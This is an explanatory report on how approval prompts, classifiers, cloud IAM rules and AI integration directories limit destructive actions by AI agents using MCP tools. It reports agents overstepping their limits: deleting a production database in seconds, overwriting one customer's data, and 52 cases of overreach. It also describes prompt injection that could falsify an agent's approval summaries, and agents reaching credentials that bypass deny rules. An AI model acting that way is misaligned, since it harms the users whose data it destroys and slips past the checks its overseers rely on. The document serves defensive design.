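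Prompting unless a tool is labelled safe has by far the largest effect of any change that hosts can make alone, and it matches the specification's cautious defaults. The remaining 5.4% comes from tools classed as destructive in the study but labelled read-only or non-destructive by their servers. Some of these labels may be fair, because the study's coders sometimes counted reversible actions as destructive. But the flagging program missed many tools, and including those raises the share to at least 10.6% across all hosts. A stricter host could skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, so that it would also prompt for tools wrongly labelled non-destructive.

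Hosts that follow the cautious defaults show many extra prompts, and missing annotations are a major cause. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. A host that follows the defaults would prompt for every one of these unannotated tools, including those that only read data.

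Afsar also tested a hand-picked set of well-known servers, where the share without annotations was 41.5%. Figures based on popular servers therefore make labelling look more common than it is. His random sample excludes remote servers and covers only those that run on the user's machine and come from one package system, which make up about 31% of the registry.

Every server that Afsar could check had labels on either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122). A few hours spent labelling one server's tools could spare its users most of the unnecessary prompts. But authors also have a reason to label an unsafe tool as safe, since users may prefer an integration that interrupts them less. The AI companies that run integration directories could check for false labels, as could a customer's own reviewer.

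### What people do with the prompts

More prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, because most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently do say no when a question seems worth their attention.

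Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The 13.6% warrants caution because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own data at risk, and because Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with its own classifier. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the stakes stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

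*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired. They also describe an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated check, and some wrote standing rules beforehand. The standing rules blocked the least overreach,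 and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Users who turn on automatic approval may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of judging each step. That may work for code, which they can change back, but it works badly for deletion, which can finish before they interrupt. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

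Anthropic has moved most of these decisions from users to a classifier. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans have sent tool calls to the classifier by default, and in late October the company began extending this to most of its Claude apps. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent.

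A classifier is not an approval step, because no person decides. Anthropic's figures suggest that it prevents more harm than a tired user does, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Yao and colleagues do not count a call as unapproved when a classifier reviews it, so their 47.5% figure for applications including closed-source ones could stay the same even as fewer people are asked.

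The information in a confirmation prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start, and some of these violations were apparent only from the earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
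|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made better decisions when prompts gave them more information, though the last improvement, from rearranging the same facts, could be due to chance. Even with the best version, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of all requests in the test were unsafe. A user who has just approved forty harmless calls has much less reason to be suspicious. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, which is acceptable for a few deletions a week but not for hundreds of prompts a day. A company that knows which of its tools delete things can require approval for those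 alone and give the approver enough information to judge.

### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

A user can also read an approval prompt carefully and still approve an action different from the one that runs. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that coding agents often write the summary in their own approval dialogs. If planted instructions have taken control of the agent, that summary may be false. Weng proposes a separate program, which the agent cannot influence, to intercept the real action, describe it to the user, and apply the approval only to that exact action.

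Weng built a prototype of the parts that describe the action and tie the approval to it, but not the part that intercepts the action. He ran it on two public collections of commands. Among 1,330 known misuses of ordinary command-line programs, it let 10.0% pass without a warning, all through programs on its trusted list. Among 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program was not on that list. A longer list would reduce unnecessary prompts but let more misuse through. Weng does not claim to avoid this trade-off, and he leaves open whether people would understand an accurate description.

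Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls should be easier to describe truthfully than shell commands because they have a named tool and structured arguments. The MCP specification says hosts should show these arguments to the user before calling the server. The arguments to `delete_volume` show nearly everything the call requests, but when a tool accepts a database query or a deployment template, they can be as hard to read as a script.

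When nobody is attacking, agents appear to make the calls they proposed. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents ask before acting, continues some runs after the user explicitly approves a proposed call. People compared 40 of the resulting calls with the proposals and judged all 40 equivalent.

The same tool call can have a different effect later, a problem that *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls "stale consent". Suppose a user approves deleting every volume tagged `unused`, and a colleague's script tags three more before the call runs. A check that ties approval to the arguments would pass because they have not changed, and the server would delete volumes the user never saw. The paper proposes tying approval to the effect, which a trial run can establish beforehand. For this tool, the server could list the matching volumes when it asks the user, then delete only those.

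## How do cloud platforms limit what an agent can delete or deploy?

A cloud platform checks permissions itself, so it can refuse a call even when nobody has read the approval prompt. AWS, Google Cloud and Railway also run MCP servers for their own platforms, so they can tell which requests came through those servers, but they use this information differently. By default, AWS lets an agent do whatever its user can do and leaves stricter rules to administrators. Google Cloud requires a separate permission to call a tool. Railway mostly labels its dangerous tools and relies on the host to ask the user.

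### AWS: one tool for thousands of operations

The AWS MCP Server became generally available on 6 May 2026. AWS runs it, so the customer installs at most a small proxy program. AWS (2026) announced that agents can call any AWS API through a single tool, `aws___call_aws`, but AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* says the tool supports most of the more than 15,000 APIs. The same tool both lists and deletes storage buckets, so a reviewer who searches the tool list for "delete" will find nothing. AI companies have rules about such catch-all tools in their directories.

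A second tool, `aws___run_script`, runs Python code that the agent writes. The code runs in a sandbox, away from the user's files, but it can call AWS's APIs many times in parallel, so one approval of a script could cover hundreds of deletions.

The server has no permissions of its own. AWS (2026) describes in its user guide what happens to a call:

1. The proxy signs the request with the user's AWS credentials.
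2. The server checks the signature and adds two context keys, which are labels that permission rules can test.
3. The server forwards the request to the service concerned, such as the storage service S3.
4. That service checks the user's permissions in Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's permission system, and then runs or refuses the request.

By default, the server lets an agent do anything the user could do directly. A new IAM role starts with no permissions, but according to a post on AWS's security blog, developers often give agents their own administrator credentials or production roles. Amazon employees described the same habit after the Kiro incident.

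Someone who works across several AWS accounts can configure several credential profiles. The proxy then adds an optional argument to the tools that lets the agent choose a profile for each call. If one profile has access to production, the agent chooses when to use it.

Users can also connect through OAuth, without the proxy. This gives the agent no extra permissions, but it affects how quickly a company can stop the agent. AWS warns that access tokens it has already issued keep working for up to an hour after an administrator revokes a session. To stop the agent immediately, the administrator has to add an IAM rule that denies requests from that sign-in session.

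### A rule that applies only to agents

Two AWS context keys let an administrator treat an agent differently from the person whose credentials it uses. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request comes through any MCP server that AWS manages. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. Both keys are much stronger evidence than an annotation because AWS adds them after the request leaves the user's machine, so the caller can't forge them.

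The policy below follows an example AWS published when it introduced the keys. It lets an agent read from S3 but not delete from it. S3 stores files, called objects, in buckets.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadForEveryone",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoDeletesThroughMCP",
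      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Version` | Selects the version of the policy language. It is not the date of this policy. |
| `Sid` | Names the statement for human readers and changes nothing. |
| `Allow` and its `Action` | Permit reading an object and listing what a bucket contains. |
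| `Resource: "*"` | Applies the statement to every bucket and object. |
| `Deny` and its `Action` | Refuse to delete an object or a bucket. |
| `Condition` | Limits the refusal to requests that came through an AWS-managed MCP server. |

The first statement has no condition, so it applies to both people and agents. The policy above does not let a developer delete objects. If another policy does, she can delete them herself, but the deletion fails when her agent tries it through the managed server, because a matching `Deny` in IAM overrides every `Allow`.

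The policy blocks only the two actions it names. An agent that also has permission to write could replace an object with an empty one, which destroys the contents unless the bucket keeps old versions. It could also set a lifecycle rule that makes S3 delete objects after a certain number of days. Other services have their own delete actions. A similar example in AWS's reference guide includes `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, but a complete list would be long, and someone would have to update it as AWS adds operations.

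It is safer to list what the agent may do and deny the rest. IAM supports this with `NotAction`:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

This statement denies everything except the two reads when a request comes through a managed server. AWS's product page also explains that a policy can make the server read-only even if the user's role can write. But the agent then can't deploy anything, and deploying may be why the team installed the server.

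Deployments are harder to control with these keys. When an agent submits a CloudFormation template, the MCP server sends a request to CloudFormation, which then makes the requests that create and delete resources. AWS defines the keys by the requests the MCP server makes. CloudFormation may also use its own role, which is not covered by a rule attached to the developer's role. A ban on `s3:DeleteBucket` might therefore not stop a template that removes a bucket. A reviewer can test this on a disposable stack. An administrator can also let the agent create change sets but deny it the actions that execute them, update a stack or delete a stack. The agent could then prepare a deployment, but a person would have to execute it.

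### When a key is missing

Rules that use these keys can also block people by accident. On the reference page, AWS says that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` returns false when a person calls a service directly, but also that the key is included only when an MCP server makes the request. According to the security blog, direct requests do not include it. This makes no difference to a rule that denies requests when the key is true. But if a rule allows deletion only when the key is false, a missing key fails IAM's ordinary Boolean test, and people lose the permission as well. The variant `BoolIfExists` avoids this by accepting a missing key.

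AWS's first post on the keys has a similar problem. One example is meant to allow operations on EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service, through the EKS server but not through the general AWS server. It denies any request in which `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` does not equal the EKS server's name. IAM treats a missing key as "not equal", so the rule also blocks an engineer who calls EKS directly. The security blog's version fixes this with a second condition, which limits the denial to requests that came through a managed MCP server.

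Someone would probably notice these mistakes quickly, because they would keep an engineer from working. A rule that no longer blocks anything is much easier to miss.

### Deny rules that no longer deny

During the AWS MCP Server's preview, IAM had separate permissions for using it: `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. An administrator could deny the last one to stop agents from changing anything. AWS has since stopped checking these permissions, and it warns on its troubleshooting page that rules using them have no effect. An old deny rule left in a policy still looks as if it works, but it no longer stops the agent from making changes.

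This control fails open after an update, even if the customer has changed nothing. AWS's suggested replacement denies every action that comes through a managed MCP server, which suits a company that wanted to block the server entirely. A company that had denied only `CallReadWriteTool` would lose its read access too, so it needs something like the `NotAction` statement above. A reviewer can search the company's policies for `aws-mcp:` and then try a harmless write in a test account to see whether it is blocked.

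### The same credentials outside the managed server

The keys do not cover an agent that uses the same credentials by another route. Requests from a command line or a Python script go straight to AWS without the keys, so the `Deny` in the S3 policy does not apply. AWS acknowledges this on its security blog: "The agent has two paths to the same AWS API". On its product page, however, AWS describes an agent that would have deleted a production table but, with the toolkit, can only suggest the deletion because IAM keeps it read-only. That is true only if the agent has no other way to use credentials that can delete the table.

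AWS's toolkit also includes a file of recommended rules instructing the agent to use the MCP server for API calls, but the model may not follow them. If an agent on AWS had a command line and a stored token, as at PocketOS, it could call the API without going through the server, and the context keys would not protect the company.

File uploads may be another gap. The server provides a pre-signed URL, a web address that carries permission for one transfer, and the file goes directly to the bucket. A rule against overwriting that depends on the keys might not apply to these uploads, so they also need to be tested.

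AWS recommends limits that apply no matter how the agent connects. If the agent's role lacks `s3:DeleteObject`, the agent can't delete objects through either the MCP server or the command line. A security team can also attach a permissions boundary, which sets the maximum permissions a role can have. If the agent shares the developer's role, however, the boundary restricts the developer too. The simplest solution is to give the agent its own role, but the developer must then make sure the agent can't find the developer's credentials on the same machine.

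AWS does not add context keys to requests from MCP servers that customers run themselves. Instead, the customer's code can request temporary credentials for each tool call and attach a session policy, so that the credentials permit only what both the role and the session policy allow. For example, a server whose role can delete objects could attach AWS's `ReadOnlyAccess` policy whenever the agent calls a reporting tool. This is the narrowest of AWS's arrangements because the permissions can change with every call, but it depends on the customer's code. The server can also tag its sessions as coming from an AI so that other rules can match them, but because the server writes those tags itself, a modified server could leave them out.

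AWS announced more controls in December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, a preview service called Greenlight keeps agents within limits that a company defines. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS has also previewed separate identities for individual agents. The context keys are needed mainly because agents borrow their users' credentials. Separate identities address that problem, but they will help only if agents no longer have access to their users' credentials.

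### What AWS records

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, can record both the agent's tool call and the request that followed. According to AWS's logging guide, the entry for the tool call includes an exact copy of its parameters. The entry for the request lists the developer's role as the caller, but its `invokedBy` field contains `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, so an investigator can tell the agent's deletions from the developer's. CloudTrail drops the `aws___` prefix from tool names, so they may differ from the names the host displays.

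According to the user guide, CloudTrail logs all API calls. But according to the security blog, AWS classes requests from its MCP servers as data events, and customers must enable logging for those. Under the default settings, an agent could delete a bucket without the deletion appearing in the company's stored logs.

Even with a complete log, an investigator also needs the host's record of the conversation to find out why the agent made the call. AWS also recommends alarms for deletions, but they go off only after something has been deleted. None of the server's tools reverses a deletion, so recovery depends on the versions, snapshots or backups that the customer has set up in each service.

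### Google Cloud: a permission for calling tools

To call a tool on one of Google Cloud's MCP servers, a person or agent needs the MCP Tool User role as well as the usual roles for the product behind the tool, according to Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management*. An engineer who can delete a database through the console therefore can't do it through MCP until an administrator grants the extra role. AWS dropped its equivalent requirement after customers asked for simpler permissions.

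The extra role alone does not distinguish reading from deleting. For that, an administrator can add a deny policy to a project, a folder of projects or the whole organization. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a policy that applies to all callers and refuses a tool call when this expression is true:

```text
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
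```

The first part looks up whether Google has marked the tool as read-only. The `false` inside the brackets is the value to use if the tool has no such mark, so an unmarked tool is treated as one that can write, and the call fails. The MCP specification recommends the same cautious default for annotations, but here the platform enforces it, whether or not the host shows a prompt. This works because Google writes the labels, runs the servers and checks the permissions. Google can't vouch for other companies' servers in this way, and its deny policies don't apply to them.

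The deny policy applies to each tool as a whole. Google Cloud's example is BigQuery, its service for analysing large datasets. The BigQuery server has read-only tools that describe datasets, and a tool called `execute_sql` that can run any query. Because a query can delete data, `execute_sql` counts as a write tool, so the policy blocks it, even for harmless queries. A team that needs those queries could leave the tool available and give the agent a read-only BigQuery role, so that BigQuery refuses deletions.

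Administrators can also write rules based on a tool's name, the service behind it or the OAuth client, which identifies the application making the call. A company could use an OAuth client rule to block one host from its production project while allowing another.

Google checks the attributes in this policy only for the permission to call MCP tools, so they do not restrict an agent that uses Google's command-line program or calls an API directly. They also cannot restrict calls to the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organizes a customer's projects, because Google checks that permission on a project and calls to this server do not belong to one. A reviewer should find out which of the server's tools can make changes.

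### Allowlists, screening and recovery

Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* also recommends an allowlist on the host's side, a list of the only tools the host may load, because a trusted server can add tools silently. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the allowlist is a setting in a file on the user's computer. The user can change that file, and perhaps an agent with permission to edit files can too. The deny policy protects better against new tools that write, because it applies on Google's side and blocks anything not marked read-only.

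Google also recommends Model Armor, a service that screens the content passing between an agent and its tools. It may catch planted instructions before the model reads them, but it is less likely to help with an accident like the one at PocketOS, which involved no planted text. Google's guide also recommends enclosing untrusted text in clear markers and instructing the model to treat it only as data. That may reduce the risk, but it still depends on the model following that instruction.

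The guide recommends that customers give each agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs, and that they prepare for the worst case. Most of Google's storage products have recovery features, but customers are responsible for enabling and configuring them.

### Railway: labels and previews

Railway has two MCP servers, which offer different tools. The remote one runs on Railway's machines. The local one is part of Railway's command-line program and is meant for computers that can't reach the remote server. The table lists the main destructive tools described in Railway's documentation.

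| Server | Tool | What Railway says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | `accept-deploy` | Commits staged changes and deploys them; destructive |
| Remote | `delete-automation`, `delete-automation-trigger` | Destructive |
| Remote | `delete-feature-flag` | Marked as destructive |
| Remote | `redeploy`, `railway-agent` | Not marked in the tool list, but named as destructive in the security advice |
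| Local | `remove_volume`, `remove_bucket`, `remove_service` | Named as destructive in the security advice |

The remote server has no tool named for deleting a volume, but the local server does. The local server marks destructive tools, shows a preview, and then requires a second call with `confirm: true`, a flag that the model can set itself.

Railway says in its documentation that "clients prompt for confirmation" for several of the remote tools, but adds that this applies to clients that respect the labels. Most hosts ignore them, and Cline, which Railway lists as a supported host, does not prompt by default. An agent in Cline with default settings could therefore call `accept-deploy` and change a production system without asking anyone for confirmation, unless Railway's server has a check that the page does not mention.

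How the user connects the agent affects how much it can reach. With OAuth, the user selects which workspaces and projects the host can access, and the tokens are short-lived. The default connection reuses the user's command-line login and doesn't include that selection. Railway doesn't accept project tokens on the server because it wants a user's identity for billing and audit records. This makes it easier to tell who was responsible for a call, but it rules out the narrowest of Railway's ordinary tokens. A reviewer should therefore prefer OAuth where the host supports it, and check which projects the user selected.

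Railway's tool list has also grown. An earlier version of its page lists no database tools, while the current one includes tools that delete a backup, drop an index, reset a database password and restore a database to an earlier time. Some of these prompt for approval. A company that approved the server before the change would now be connected to one that can delete its backups. An agent that damages a database and then deletes its backups could remove the customer's own means of recovery. Restoring a database can also lose data if it discards what customers have entered since the chosen time.

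Railway's instructions for agents describe `railway mcp` as the local server, but according to its current documentation, the command connects to the remote one. Two machines with the same configuration could therefore offer different tools if they have different versions of Railway's program. The only reliable way to know which tools are available is to check the tool list that the host received.

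### What `railway-agent` can do

Most tools on the remote server perform one named operation, but `railway-agent` accepts a request in ordinary language and passes it to Railway's own AI agent, which decides what to do. Customers use the same agent, with the same tools, in Railway's dashboard (Railway, 2026). Railway's examples include adding a database to a project and connecting it to a running service. The agent can also investigate failed builds and propose code changes, and customers can connect it to Notion, Sentry and their own MCP servers.

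This makes the tool hard to review. Its name and input schema do not limit what it might do, and neither would a gateway that checks only the tool's name. A person who approves the call sees a sentence such as "fix the failing service", but not the steps that Railway's agent will choose. Planted instructions can also enter through the connections to other services, since the second agent may read content that the first never saw.

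Abdelwahab explained that Railway's agent stages destructive operations for the user to review. In the dashboard, this is a real approval step if a person has to click to commit the changes. Through MCP, one model may have access to both `railway-agent` and `accept-deploy`, which commits staged changes. If `accept-deploy` also commits changes staged by Railway's agent, that model could request a deletion and then approve it. A reviewer can test this with a disposable volume.

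Staging deletions also doesn't help when the harmful step looks like ordinary configuration. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a Railway customer, denseflux, described asking an agent, apparently Railway's own, to install the program LiteLLM next to a production application. According to the customer, the agent created a new database for LiteLLM but gave the program the connection details of the production database, and LiteLLM overwrote the data. The customer had no backups because the cheaper plan did not include them. Railway said in an automated reply that it does not restore data after "user-initiated actions like this".

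This is one customer's account, and it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But the mistake it describes didn't require a delete tool or a deleted volume. Railway's soft delete can't fix a volume that still exists but has the wrong contents, so only a backup would have helped.

### The three designs compared

| | AWS managed server | Google Cloud servers | Railway remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
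| Destructive operations available | Most of what AWS's APIs can do, through one tool | Varies by product, such as any query in BigQuery | Deployments, backups and database changes, plus whatever `railway-agent` can do |
| Credential | The user's AWS identity | The caller's Google Cloud identity | The user's login, or an OAuth token for selected projects |
| Blocked by default | Nothing the user could do directly | Every tool, until the caller has the MCP role | No named tool |
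| What the customer can block | Any action, for requests through the managed server | All tools not marked read-only, or particular tools, services and hosts | Projects left out of the OAuth selection |
| Ways to undo a mistake | Recovery features of each service | Recovery features of each product, if enabled | Soft delete for volumes, and backups |
| Main gap | Command line and scripts with the same credentials | Command line, direct API calls and other companies' servers | Hosts that ignore labels, and open-ended requests to `railway-agent` |

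Google's design is the safest of the three for an agent that only needs to read, because one policy covers every tool on the servers it governs and blocks unmarked tools by default. AWS's rules are more precise, since they can allow one operation and refuse another within the same tool, but the administrator has to know which operations are dangerous. Railway's server needs the least configuration but gives the customer the least control over individual tools.

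On all three platforms, if a rule restricts only the type of action, an agent allowed to delete volumes can still delete the wrong one. Restricting the agent to particular resources can help. AWS policies can name the buckets and tables an agent may change, and on any of the platforms a company can keep production in a separate account or project that the agent's credential does not cover. The agent can then still delete the wrong test volume, but it can't reach customer data by any route.

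## What do AI companies check before they list an integration?

Many customers find integrations through a directory, a catalogue that an AI company offers its users and reviews to some degree. Anthropic runs one for Claude, and OpenAI runs one that ChatGPT and Codex share. Both companies check how an integration divides and labels its tools, which matters for destructive tools, but they don't examine what a particular customer's agent could delete.

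Both directories accept tools that delete or deploy, but they exclude integrations that move money. Under Anthropic's directory policy, software may not transfer financial assets without Anthropic's written agreement. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit integrations from carrying out money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades. Fraud and financial regulation are more likely reasons for this difference than the size of the possible harm, since the deletion at PocketOS hurt more businesses than most mistaken payments would.

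### Anthropic's rules for tools

Anthropic calls integrations connectors and requires them to read and write through separate tools. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both safe HTTP methods, such as GET, which asks for data, and unsafe ones, such as DELETE. For an imaginary storage platform, the difference looks like this:

```text
Rejected:  api_request(method, path, body)

Allowed:   get_volume(volume_id)
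           rename_volume(volume_id, name)
           delete_volume(volume_id)
```

A user who lets the agent read volumes through `api_request` without asking also lets it delete them. Anthropic doesn't accept such a tool, even if its description explains which uses are safe. The company recommends separate tools for creating, updating and deleting but doesn't require them, so a single `manage_volume` tool that both renames and deletes could pass. Users of that tool could not allow renaming without also allowing deletion.

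The rule is harder to apply when the model writes a query, because the same kind of web request can carry a harmless search or a command that deletes a table. Anthropic accepts tools with freeform paths, queries or request bodies if the description names the target API or links to its documentation. That may help the model write valid requests, but it doesn't limit what those requests do. Anthropic's detailed test mentions only HTTP methods, so it is unclear whether a general database tool must be split. A careful developer could offer a query tool with a read-only database login.

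Every tool also needs a title and a label: `readOnlyHint: true` if it only reads data, or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. Depending on the user, organisation and conversation settings, Claude can use these labels to decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool. Labels may therefore matter more in Claude than in most of the open-source hosts Yao and colleagues examined, where they had almost no effect. During submission, Anthropic groups the tools by label and flags any without one. Software can easily find a missing label, but finding a false one requires knowing what the tool does.

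Tool descriptions must match what the tools do. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to use other tools the user didn't request, which are common signs of tool poisoning. The developer must also use its own API or have permission to pass requests on to another company's API. This rule should keep strangers from offering an unofficial server for another company's cloud platform and collecting credentials that can be used to delete things. However, the submitter only declares whose API it is, and Anthropic doesn't require proof that the submitter controls the server's domain.

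### Community and Verified connectors

Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, but on Team and Enterprise plans only an Owner can. The submitter accepts seven policy statements and confirms that they have run every tool. Anthropic then scans the submission automatically for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it with a Community label. A person also reviews some submissions.

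Reviewers run a functional test of each tool in a connector before giving it the Verified label. Developers cannot apply for the label. Anthropic automatically selects candidates from listings flagged as highly useful to Claude users, and the damage a connector could do does not affect the choice. A specialised connector that can delete production databases might therefore keep its Community label while reviewers test a popular connector for searching recipes.

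To pass, a tool must return a successful response when given valid parameters. For a delete tool, this presumably means that a reviewer uses it to delete something in a test account and the deletion succeeds. The test could expose a tool that is described as archiving files but erases them, if the reviewer checks the account afterwards. It shows little about what happens when an agent picks the wrong file. Anthropic's review criteria also do not require the server to ask for confirmation.

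Anthropic now claims less for its Verified label. An earlier version of its *Connectors directory* page described Verified connectors as reviewed "for security, reliability, and compatibility". Anthropic has since removed that description and now warns on the page that verification "isn't a security audit". A company that approved a connector because of the older wording should review that approval.

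Anthropic says that once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's. The developer can change the tools after the review. Anthropic promises ongoing reviews in its policy but gives no schedule there, and it advises users to watch for unexpected changes.

### OpenAI's review before publication

OpenAI calls its listings plugins, and each can contain an MCP server, skills or both. OpenAI checks publishers more thoroughly than Anthropic does, requiring each one to verify its identity as an individual or a business. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the publisher must also prove that it controls the server's domain or a parent domain by placing a token at a set address there. These checks let a customer know who is responsible for a delete tool, but they don't make the tool safe.

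OpenAI next scans the server and stores each tool's name, description, input schema and annotations. The developer must set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to true or false for every tool rather than rely on MCP's defaults.

For a time, developers also had to justify each of these values in writing. An OpenAI employee announced in the company's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* that the form would start rejecting submissions without these explanations. For a destructive tool, OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* require developers to explain what is irreversible, under which conditions, and what safeguards exist, such as a confirmation or a dry run. The current guidelines no longer require justifications, although that older page and OpenAI's list of submission errors still do.

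Dropping the justifications removes a useful prompt for developers to think about whether a user could undo each action. It probably doesn't weaken enforcement much, because a justification never overrode an annotation. A developer who called a tool "functionally read-only" still had to correct the annotation on the server.

OpenAI rejected some submissions over their labels. In replies to the employee's announcement, one developer quoted a rejection notice for annotations that "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". Another complained that OpenAI had rejected the same app four times, after waits of one to two weeks each, without identifying the mislabelled tool. It is less clear how reviewers judged the tools' behaviour. A third developer, rejected over test cases, found no log entries suggesting that anyone had tested the server. These are a few complaints about an earlier version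 of the process, and developers whose submissions passed had less reason to post.

OpenAI currently requires five positive test cases, three negative ones, a video and, if users must sign in, a test account with sample data. A positive case gives a user's prompt, the tools the plugin should call and the expected result. A negative case describes something the plugin should not do. OpenAI's sample plugin can only search, read and summarise notes, and one of its negative cases uses the prompt "Delete all my notes."

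A plugin that can delete notes needs a harder test case. For example, the user might ask it to delete a project's notes when two projects have nearly the same name, and the expected result would be a question about which project the user means. But developers write their own test cases, and OpenAI does not ask for one per tool, so a plugin with forty tools could pass with five cases that never involve deletion. Anthropic's Verified review is stricter here because it tests every tool.

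OpenAI's rules on confirmation have also become less explicit. An older edition of the guidelines, *Plugins*, required "clear labels and friction" for destructive actions and gave confirmation as an example. The current edition states only that annotations do not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations. Like the MCP specification, it doesn't say whether the host or the server should ask for confirmation. OpenAI does tell developers who already publish for Claude to test that destructive tools require "the intended confirmation". Their Claude approval does not transfer, so they must also go through OpenAI's review.

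### When the server changes before the scan

After publication, OpenAI scans each plugin's server daily and compares its tools with the published definitions. If the developer has removed a tool, OpenAI removes it from the plugin. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If the developer has changed a definition, the old one stays in use until the new one passes.

This improves on the agent frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined, which made no such comparison. However, OpenAI acknowledges that "server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them." OpenAI stores the tool definitions but not the server's code, and every call goes to the live server.

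The gap can affect honest developers too. Suppose a notes plugin has an `export_notes` tool that copies notes to another folder. The developer updates it to delete the originals after copying them, and correctly relabels it as destructive.

1. The developer deploys the change, and the server starts deleting originals at once.
2. Until the next scan, ChatGPT and Codex still use the old definition, which describes a harmless copy.
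3. The scan finds the new definition. If the automated checks flag a problem, OpenAI holds the update and the old definition stays in use.
4. The model receives the correct description and label only after the update passes.

During this time, a host that relies on the label might not ask the user before deleting notes. OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the published definition and to roll back any change that breaks it. In this example, the developer could leave `export_notes` unchanged and add a separate `move_notes` tool, which users couldn't use until it had passed review.

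### Three meanings of "destructive"

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic and OpenAI define the `destructiveHint` label differently. In MCP, a change is destructive if it does more than add something, and the MCP blog advises developers to set the label to false for additive operations. Anthropic requires the label on tools that modify or delete data.

OpenAI has broadened its definition of the label. In *Define tools*, the label applies to outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. The current guidelines also cover deletion, overwriting, cancellation and the removal of someone's access, and exempt only additive changes that have none of these effects. Under these guidelines, being able to undo an action is not enough reason to set the label to false.

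The table shows how these definitions apply to two tools. One redeploys a running service, replacing the current copy with a fresh one. The other moves a file to a recycle bin, where the owner can restore it within 30 days.

| Definition | Redeploy | Reversible delete |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Probably destructive, since it replaces something | Destructive |
| Anthropic | Unclear if no stored data changes | Destructive |
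| OpenAI, *Define tools* | Not destructive if the old version is easy to restore | Not destructive |
| OpenAI, current guidelines | Destructive, since it is not purely additive | Destructive |

Anthropic's wording fits the redeploy tool poorly because redeploying may change a running system without touching its data. A developer would probably still label the tool destructive, since Anthropic expects one of two labels on every tool and this one isn't read-only. Railway labels its own `redeploy` tool inconsistently, which reflects the same uncertainty.

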